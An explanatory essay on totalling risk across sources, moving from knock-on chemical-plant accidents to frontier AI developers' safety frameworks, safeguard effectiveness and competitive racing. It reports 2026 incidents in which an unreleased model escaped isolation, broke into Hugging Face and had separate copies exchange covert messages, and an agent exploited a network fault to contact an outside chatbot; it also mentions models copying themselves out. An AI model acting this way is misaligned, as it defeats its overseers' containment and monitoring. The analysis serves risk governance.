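In a knock-on accident, also called a domino accident, one plant's failure sets off another's. An exploding tank may throw metal through the wall of the next, or burning liquid may flow under it. Suppose that two neighbouring plants each have a fire from their own causes once in 1,000 years, and that each fire kills 100 people at the plant where it burns (invented figures). If a fire at either plant has a 10% chance of spreading to the other, the two plants together produce:

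- two accidents per 1,000 years, the same as without any spreading
- 0.22 expected deaths a year, up from 0.20
- an accident that kills 200 people once in 5,000 years

If fire could not spread between the plants, both would burn in the same year about once in a million years. The spread of fire adds only 10% to the expected deaths, but it makes burning both plants in the same year 200 times as frequent.

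A total can miss this even if each plant's analyst is careful, so somebody has to study the two plants together. If both analysts include fires that spread from the other plant, each will report 1.1 fires per 1,000 years. Adding their reports gives the right number of expected deaths, but it counts 2.2 accidents per 1,000 years when there are only 2, and it shows none that kills more than 100 people.

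At Canvey, the assessor's request had named such interactions, and by Braine's account the HSE's team did consider them. The team described a storage tank blowing up and piercing other tanks and pipes with splinters, and an explosion sending burning liquid from several tanks towards homes. Some of its recommendations, such as banks of earth or concrete around tanks, would also help to stop one accident from causing another. The Rijnmond pilot was less suited to the problem because it studied six separate installations. It could treat an explosion at a neighbouring plant as a cause of failure, but it couldn't trace how a fire would spread through plants that nobody had analysed.

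### A quicker method for a whole area

By the 1990s there was a standard way to survey an area without a full study of each plant. The IAEA's *Manual for the classification and prioritization of risks due to major accidents* (1996) describes the method, which grew out of an inventory procedure for South Holland, the Dutch province that includes the Rijnmond. Four United Nations bodies sponsored the manual.

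The user first draws a boundary, usually around 10 to 200 square kilometres under one local government. The user then lists every fixed installation and transport route that handles dangerous materials, and removes those too far from homes to matter. A petrol station counts only if there are homes within 50 metres, while a store of toxic gas can count from as far as 10 kilometres away. The user treats each one-kilometre stretch of a transport route as a separate source.

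For each source, the number of deaths outside the site is

deaths = A × δ × f_A × f_d × f_m

where A is the area that the accident affects, in hectares, and δ is the number of people per hectare in the populated part. The factors f_A and f_d reduce the result if homes fill only part of the area, and f_m reduces it if people have time to flee or take shelter. For example, a fire in a walled store of 2,000 tonnes of petrol affects about 1.5 hectares. At 20 people per hectare it could kill up to 30, and fewer if the village covers only part of that area.

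The user then estimates the frequency from historical averages, corrected for safety systems, management, loading operations and wind direction. The user plots all the sources on one grid of frequency against deaths, and those that look worst receive a detailed study.

Under the manual's rule for knock-on accidents within a site, the user counts only the contents of the largest tank if separate walled pits or automatic valves divide the tanks. If open pipes or hand-operated valves connect them, the user has to assume that the tanks could release their contents together.

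The method is this fast because it simplifies. It assumes average weather, and it treats everyone inside the affected area as killed and everyone outside it as safe. It also sorts frequencies and deaths into broad categories that differ by up to a factor of ten. The IAEA therefore warns users not to compare the results with any standard of acceptable risk. Users can rely on the results to decide which plants to examine first, but not to judge whether the area as a whole is safe enough.

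### What any count has to settle

Someone has to decide when a source is too small to include, and a rule that drops every small source could drop most of the total. In its document on tolerable risk, the HSE observed that each new building development near a hazardous site adds very little to the national risk, but that all of them together would eventually add a lot if nobody controlled them. It had assessed over 5,000 such cases in 15 years. A similar concern led the New South Wales Department of Environment and Planning to study the industrial area at Port Botany in Sydney. It wanted planning guidelines that accounted for the cumulative risk from developments there.

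A measure of societal risk depends on which people it counts. The IAEA manual leaves out workers, whereas Cox and Comer saw a strong case for counting employees and residents together, because many accidents would kill both. O'Donnell (2009) explains in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* that the HSE's advice on new developments took account of people at the development but not those who already lived nearby. People who come and go also matter. Each shopper in a supermarket near a chemical plant has a tiny individual risk, but the supermarket is always full of people, so an accident would still be a disaster.

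A study has to choose **which period** to count, both for how long a source is included and for how long after an accident its victims are. Dunster observed that studies of nuclear power often followed radioactive material for decades or centuries, while studies of coal and oil usually looked only at short-term effects. *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, in The Independent, reported an HSE calculation that between 20 and 50 modern reactors would have about the same chance of killing some hundreds of people as the installations on Canvey. The HSE's director said that a Canvey accident would kill people at once or soon after, whereas most deaths from a nuclear accident would be from cancer over many years. Counting only deaths within a year of the accident would therefore make the reactors look much safer.

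The chains of events counted can include people's responses to an accident as well as knock-on failures between plants. The IAEA manual warns that an accident may cause a traffic jam, which puts more motorists within range of the accident's effects.

The total risk in the invented AI case is 2% because the case counts only twenty releases, made by five developers in one year. It leaves out a sixth developer, models that staff use internally before release, and older models still in service. It also leaves out chains of events, such as one company's model helping an attacker steal another company's model. Including any of these could raise the total without changing the 0.1% risk per release.

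## Turning capability thresholds and safety levels into probabilities

In the hypothetical example, each release has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Real developers publish capability thresholds instead of probabilities, so before a regulator can add up their risks, it has to convert each threshold into the yearly probability of an event of the same agreed severity.

### What the current levels refer to

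Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, and another if it could replace the few experts able to design new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. A fourth covers models that automate or dramatically speed up research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

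GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy matched each capability level with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, that was supposed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as level 3, but its recommendations for the industry now ask each developer for a "strong argument" about safety. For weapons, the argument must show that attackers will not become "significantly" more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but Anthropic does not give a number for "significantly".

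Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then already rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

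OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and for loss of control. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of these harms, but the tiers describe only what a model can do.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an online comparison of the three companies' documents, describes Google DeepMind's framework as the more formal risk-management procedure. After testing a model and before deploying it, the company decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It uses a safety case to help make that decision, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

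| Framework | Harms with their own thresholds | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or destabilised global systems |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
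| OpenAI, Frontier Governance | Cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control; manipulation still exploratory | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Severe harm", undefined |

An attack that killed 100 people would count as severe under one of OpenAI's frameworks but not the other. Astra's hacking ability is at the top of OpenAI's scale, but Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. The weapons thresholds look more alike, but OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023.

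### Ratings without numbers

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and give ratings in words rather than numbers. The February report rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

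The August report comes close to calculating the risk. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm, such as undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and breaks the expected harm into factors that multiply together. But Anthropic rates most of the factors with words such as "low" and "somewhat low". If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of three low factors can be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. The move from "very low" to "low" shows that the risk rose, but a regulator can't tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

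### From a scenario to a yearly figure

The conversion starts with a scenario and a severity, such as a small group making a known pathogen and releasing it, killing at least 1,000 people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain what such a definition has to settle. It must specify where harm counts, which for AI probably means anywhere in the world. It also needs a test of causation, which should require at least that the harm would not have happened without the model. A period of 12 months fits company planning, but a weapons project can take several years, so it is safer to count each attack in the year it happens, regardless of when the planning began.

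A developer may already have an estimate for another severity, such as 50 deaths. If frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, as the committee on British ports assumed, dividing that estimate by 20 gives a rough figure for 1,000 deaths. Pandemics may not follow that rule, so a separate estimate is better.

The analyst then breaks the scenario into steps and estimates each one with and without the model. All the figures here are invented, and each percentage assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

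| Step | Without the model | With the model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 3 |
| The group obtains the pathogen | 20% | 20% |
| It produces enough | 20% | 40% |
| It releases the pathogen effectively | 10% | 20% |
| The release kills at least 1,000 people | 25% | 25% |
| Product: chance per year | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Without safeguards, the model adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk. Expressing the increase in points is important because the size of a relative increase depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

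A developer could measure some of the values in this table. For the production step, it could ask novices to attempt similar but harmless laboratory work, some with the model and some without. The result might be too low, because users find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after release. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound for that reason.

No laboratory can measure the number of attempted attacks. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers. A government could give every developer the same estimate of how many attacks would be attempted without AI, so that their results would not differ merely because they had guessed different numbers.

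Now suppose the safeguards prevent 90% of would-be attackers from getting any dangerous help, and the other 10% get all of it. The model then adds a tenth of 1 point, or 0.1 points a year. This matches the 0.1% per release in the invented case if each model stays in service for one year.

The last step is to estimate a range. A pessimist might expect five attempts a year with the model, a 60% chance of production, a 40% chance of effective release, and 30% of attackers getting past the safeguards. With those inputs, the model adds 1.7 points. An optimist might use two attempts, 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same order, and get about 0.01 points, roughly 140 times less.

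Such extremes require errors in the same direction at every step. If four estimates are each uncertain by a factor of three either way, their product could be off by a factor of 81. But if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by only a factor of nine either way, at the same level of confidence.

Developers should also report a mean with their range, because means can be added across releases and medians generally cannot. Suppose that 0.1 percentage points is the median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below, and that the 90% range extends by a factor of nine either way. The mean is then about 0.24 points, because the high possibilities pull it up. Adding medians for the twenty releases gives 2% a year, while adding means gives nearly 5%.

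### What the safeguards are worth

Developers can easily overestimate how much their safeguards reduce risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If four layers each independently stopped 90% of failures, only one failure in 10,000 would get through.

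An incident in July 2026 shows why that multiplication is risky, because one weakness defeated two barriers. During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the model exploited an internal service for downloading software components. Copies of the model that were supposed to be separate used the service to leave each other messages, and it also gave them a way onto the internet.

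Monitoring might have caught the escape, but Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running it on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. An estimate of a safeguard's effect therefore has to include the chance that the safeguard is not in use. OpenAI has since required a new form of monitoring when training its most capable models, which adds about 20% in extra computing.

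A second incident gives some figures for how fast safeguards work. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. That would help much more if harm took an hour than if it took ten seconds.

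Safety cases can combine such evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

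The November document divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, and it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. A safety case sets out the assumptions behind a claim of safety. Even if it gives no probability, an analyst can estimate the chance that each assumption is false.

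The stages need separate estimates. A model in research is supposed to have no internet access, while a model used by staff can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. If an analyst estimated only the risk after release, the total would leave out both 2026 incidents.

### Working backwards from a limit

Koessler and colleagues would use the same calculation in reverse. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit unless the developer added safeguards.

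Suppose one developer, with one model in service, may add at most 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk in the pathogen scenario, a fifth of the 0.1% total limit. If its safeguards stop 90% of attackers, the model without safeguards may add up to 0.2 points, which would raise the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.4%. If the model helps only with production, this means raising a group's chance of success at that step from 20% to 40%. The developer could then set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate in the novice trial.

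Turning a capability threshold into a probability gives the threshold a reason that outsiders can check and puts different dangers in the same units. A company that sets its thresholds for biology and hacking separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without knowing it.

Koessler and colleagues still want companies to make most decisions by capability thresholds, because tests of a model are more reliable than estimates of risk. They would let the estimates inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible for a single release, but a regulator that wants to total the risk across developers needs the estimates.

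Campos and colleagues add a way to keep track of the safeguards. They define a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a model's score on a test, and a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. For a given tolerance, each value of the risk indicator requires a minimum value of the control indicator. In the pathogen example, with an allowance of 0.02 points:

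| Added by the model without safeguards, per year | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 90% |
| 1 point | 98% |
| 5.8 points (the pessimist's figures) | 99.7% |

If a developer can't reach the required level of control, Campos and colleagues say it should halt development until it can. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need a specified level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They also want developers to watch for outside signs, such as criminals using language models more.

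They concede that such links between test scores and harm are still hard to establish. Verifying the controls is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that they stop 99.7% of attackers, a developer would need to run about 1,000 realistic, independent test attacks and have none succeed.

### Estimates from expert panels

SaferAI tried to establish the missing links for cyberattacks. In a 2025 pilot, it gave experts information from Cybench and asked them for probabilities. Its later report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), contains nine risk models, each describing one type of attack step by step. For each type, SaferAI estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

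Some of the estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Others came from language models playing the part of experts. SaferAI combined the estimates by simulation, drawing a value for each factor many times, which produced a distribution instead of a single number. It found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and widened the range of targets, though the reasons varied between types of attack.

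Researchers can use the simulated experts to update many estimates whenever a new model appears, but the results are weaker evidence than the human panel's. Language models share errors, so ten simulated experts may agree only because they learned from the same text. SaferAI's models also cover only cyberattacks, so they don't provide a figure for all the harms in a developer's framework.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts a broader approach from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors go through the aspects of an AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could harm society. They place each harm in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card for the system. This is a procedure, not a finding about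 how dangerous current models are. It covers more kinds of harm than SaferAI's models but relies more on judgement.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risk as the main argument against risk thresholds. There is little data on past incidents, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus to rely on instead. Breaking a scenario into steps helps, because near misses and small harms provide evidence about individual steps even when the whole chain has never happened. The September incident, for instance, provided a response time but no information about how many groups want to start a pandemic, and that part of the estimate will remain a guess for a long time.

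Attackers also adapt to safeguards, which makes their success rate harder to estimate than a pump's failure rate. Anthropic writes that it can't guarantee its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting. An analyst can include this in the estimate. If there is a 5% chance that a lasting way around the safeguards becomes public and lets every attacker through, the average share getting past them rises from 10% to 14.5%, and the model adds 0.145 points instead of 0.1. The 5% is uncertain too, and a developer would have to revise it whenever someone found a new technique.

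Critics may also object that a figure such as 0.145 looks more exact than it is. Koessler and colleagues allow for ranges, such as 1–5%, and for ranked categories, such as "likely". Ranges are more useful for a total because their ends can be added. If a regulator knows only that each of the twenty invented releases carries a separate risk of between 0.01% and 0.1% a year, the total is between 0.2% and 2%, and even the lower end is twice the limit. A crude range can therefore show that the limit is broken, although it can't always show that the limit is being kept. Categories without numbers can rank the releases but can't show whether their total risk is above or below the limit.

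A developer has a motive to produce low estimates, particularly once a limit depends on them. To make low estimates harder to engineer, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps. For example, one person would judge whether a group could obtain a pathogen, and another would judge whether the group could release it. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

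The remaining objection is that a sum over listed scenarios, however careful the estimates, leaves out the ones nobody thought of. One response is to set a stricter limit when the list is short. For example, the US aerospace industry used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. An AI regulator could similarly reserve part of the total limit for unlisted scenarios. That works only if the reserve is big enough, and there is no way to tell from the list how big it should be.

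### When two firms' figures do not add

Two developers' risk estimates can be added only if they cover the same severity of harm and the same period, and measure the increase in risk from the same fixed baseline. Suppose two developers release models that give the same attackers the same help, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.3%. If each developer assumes that the other's model is already available, both report an increase of zero, although the two models together have added 0.1 percentage points. If both measure from a world without either model, each reports 0.1 points, and the sum is twice the real increase.

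The overestimate is the safer of these two errors because the sum is still an upper bound, though it can be far above the actual risk. Suppose that each of the twenty models in the invented case adds 0.1 percentage points by letting 10% of attackers past its safeguards, and that attackers refused by one model try all the others. If an attacker's chances with each model are independent, about 88% of attackers eventually get help, and the yearly risk rises by 0.88 points. That is still almost nine times the limit of 0.1%, but a regulator that added the reports would get 2 points, more than twice the actual increase.

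Adding the upper ends of several ranges does not generally give the upper end of a range with the same confidence. If the 90% range for each of the twenty releases reaches 0.9 points, the upper ends add up to 18 points. If the errors are independent, all twenty estimates are very unlikely to be that far too low at once. But if every developer used the same government estimate of how many people attempt such attacks, an error in that figure makes all twenty estimates wrong in the same direction.

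## When one developer's release changes the risk from others

The totals so far treat each developer's risk as fixed. But a new release can change how useful other companies' models are to an attacker and how carefully those companies test and protect them, so a sum of separate estimates can be too high or too low.

### Substitution and combination

Substitution makes the sum too high, as in the earlier case of two models that give the same attackers the same help.

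Adding up developers' separate risk estimates gives too low a total when their models help with different steps of the same attack. In the invented pathogen scenario, the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is 0.2% without AI. Suppose one company's model doubles a group's chance of producing enough of the pathogen, from 20% to 40%, and another company's model doubles its chance of releasing it effectively, from 10% to 20%. Either model alone raises the yearly chance of an attack to 0.4%, but using both quadruples it to 0.8%. If each developer measures from a world without the other's model, each reports an increase of 0.2 percentage points. These add up to 0.4 points, but the true increase is 0.6 points.

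A regulator can correct for both effects by having developers measure their added risk in order of release. In this example, the first developer reports 0.2 points. The second measures against a world that already contains the first model and reports 0.4, which brings the sum to the correct 0.6. If two models are perfect substitutes, the second developer reports zero. The increases add up correctly because each measurement starts where the previous one stopped. However, somebody has to keep the running total, and each developer's share depends partly on who released first.

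### Competitive pressure

Measuring in order still fails if a release makes earlier developers less careful, because their risk rises after they have reported it. Suppose a developer in the invented case makes a release with the usual 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 1,000 people. Its four rivals hurry out their next models with less testing, and the risk of each goes from 0.1% to 0.15%:

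4 rivals × 0.05 points = 0.2 points

The rivals' reaction adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, twice as much as the release that provoked it. The release has therefore raised the total by 0.3 points, although its developer would report only 0.1. If the rivals kept the lower standard for all four of their releases that year, they would add 0.8 points, and the yearly total would rise from 2% to 2.8%. A regulator could hold the first developer responsible for some of this increase, but should not then count the same 0.8 points again in the rivals' reports.

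Rivals can also react to each other's reactions. Suppose each of the five developers lets its own risk rise by a fraction b of the average rise among the other four. If one of them relaxes its safeguards and adds x points, the total eventually rises by x / (1 − b). At b = 0.5, the reactions double the original increase, and at b = 0.9 they multiply it by ten. At b = 1, when each developer fully matches the average rise among the others, the total never stops rising.

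### Companies' rules about their competitors

Some safety frameworks allow for such reactions. In its brief of October 2025, GovAI examined 13 published frameworks and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models:

| Developer | What its framework provided in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
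| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
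| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

The Microsoft and Amazon provisions are much weaker evidence than the top two rows, because comparing a model with existing tools does not commit a company to relaxing anything.

The clauses had changed quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The company broadened the clause in October 2024. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September but kept the provision on security levels.

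Anthropic reasoned that relaxing its own safeguards in such a situation would add little risk, and it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to reduce it. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It said it would relax them only if it rigorously confirmed what the rival had done, judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and remained more protective than the rival.

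The argument behind these clauses is sound. If attackers can already get everything they need from an unprotected model, safeguards on a second model protect nobody from those attackers. The safeguards still take money and time that the company could perhaps spend on something that does reduce risk. A company that is alone in paying for safeguards may also lose customers to the less careful rival, although none of the frameworks gives that as a reason.

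### When relaxing safeguards leaves the total unchanged

For misuse, GovAI lists conditions that would have to hold even if the two models were equally capable: attackers must know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Even a modest failure of these conditions can matter. In the pathogen scenario, an unprotected model that every attacker could use would add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk. Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model, but only 80% of attackers know about it and can run it. The other 20% try a second company's better-known model, whose safeguards stop nine out of ten of them. Together the two models add 0.82 points. If the second company removes its safeguards, the total rises to 1 point. The extra 0.18 points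 are almost twice the 0.1% limit on total risk in the invented case.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm. Accidents such as bad medical advice become more common as more people are exposed, whatever other models exist. Risks of losing control also add up across models, and GovAI notes that several escaped models might share code or strategies.

A company also has to find out whether its rival's model has really crossed the threshold and whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker. Anthropic could not determine whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and applied the stronger protections anyway. Rivals may keep their safeguards secret, and outsiders may not notice measures taken before release. A company under commercial pressure has reason to resolve such doubts in favour of relaxing its own safeguards.

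GovAI describes two ways in which standards could then erode. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company triggers rapid cuts at all the others, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival works against this, but OpenAI does not say how much more protective it would be. In the "boiling frog" dynamic, small increases in risk accumulate. If each company considered an increase of 0.01 points too small to be meaningful, twenty relaxations of that size would add 0.2 points, which is twice the invented limit.

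GovAI points out that airlines aren't allowed to lower their safety measures just because a competitor has killed more passengers. It also gives the legal example of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable. The test of causation in the previous section has the same gap when either of two models would have been enough for an attack, because removing just one of them would not have prevented it.

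### Anthropic's policy change in February 2026

Under the clauses described above, a company starts with strong commitments and may weaken them if its rivals are careless. Anthropic reversed this in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. As GovAI explains in its commentary, the company now starts with weaker commitments and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too. It dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and moved its next level of security, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, into its recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower the protections already in place.

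Anthropic justifies the change by pointing out that the risk to society depends on all developers together, which is also why totals are necessary. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

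In the invented case, a developer that cancels its four releases for a year removes 0.4 points of risk. The total would still rise if the other four developers' sixteen releases together became riskier by more than 0.4 points, which means going from 0.1% to over 0.125% each. That could happen if those developers relied on safety research that the paused company no longer produced. A smaller increase would be enough if risk depends on hours of use, because customers can take their work to the rivals, and the pause would then remove little of the 0.4 points. Anthropic writes that a pause could make the world less safe but does not estimate either effect.

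The promises that replaced the implied pause cover models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument too, Anthropic will delay if necessary to match their overall protection. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make the argument, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could.

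Anthropic also promises that, whatever the rest of the industry does, it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. It won't necessarily delay a release to do so. In April 2026 the company added that it may pause in situations its promises don't cover.

GovAI was rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. It worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI preferred that Anthropic say openly what it would do rather than make a promise it was unlikely to keep.

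The new policy also makes the marginal argument more visible. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those rivals'. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These requirements would give a regulator some of the information it needs to add up the risk across developers, although Anthropic still decides when they apply.

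### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal account of competitive pressure, predates all of these policies. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

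A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. By lowering its safety slightly, by ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and would now be more likely to cause a disaster if it did, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

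s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With different formulas for teams that know more, μ = 2 gives these chances:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster because each team is less likely to win if it stays careful. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because weak teams take the most risk and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

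In this model, knowing about capabilities can increase the danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. It is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. But when μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

These percentages cannot go into a yearly total, because only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in the invented case every release can. The teams also choose once and simultaneously, so none can reward a rival for being careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every firm. The model does show that a developer's risk can depend on the number of developers. If a regulator estimated the risk from one developer among two, then multiplied by five to get the total for five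 developers, the result could be far too low.

### What later models change

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can settle into advancing at the pace of safety knowledge, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

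In one example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival always races, the leader's expected profit is about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed, a small loss that occurs only because the rival doesn't reciprocate.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm can hide its new capabilities until it deploys them. A longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so in the middle range a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about hiding information because their teams never get to respond. Frontier developers watch each other's releases and can change plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point, although it has only two firms.

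Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for more companies. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophic failure or loss of control would destroy every company's prospects, yet each company counts only its own share of that loss.

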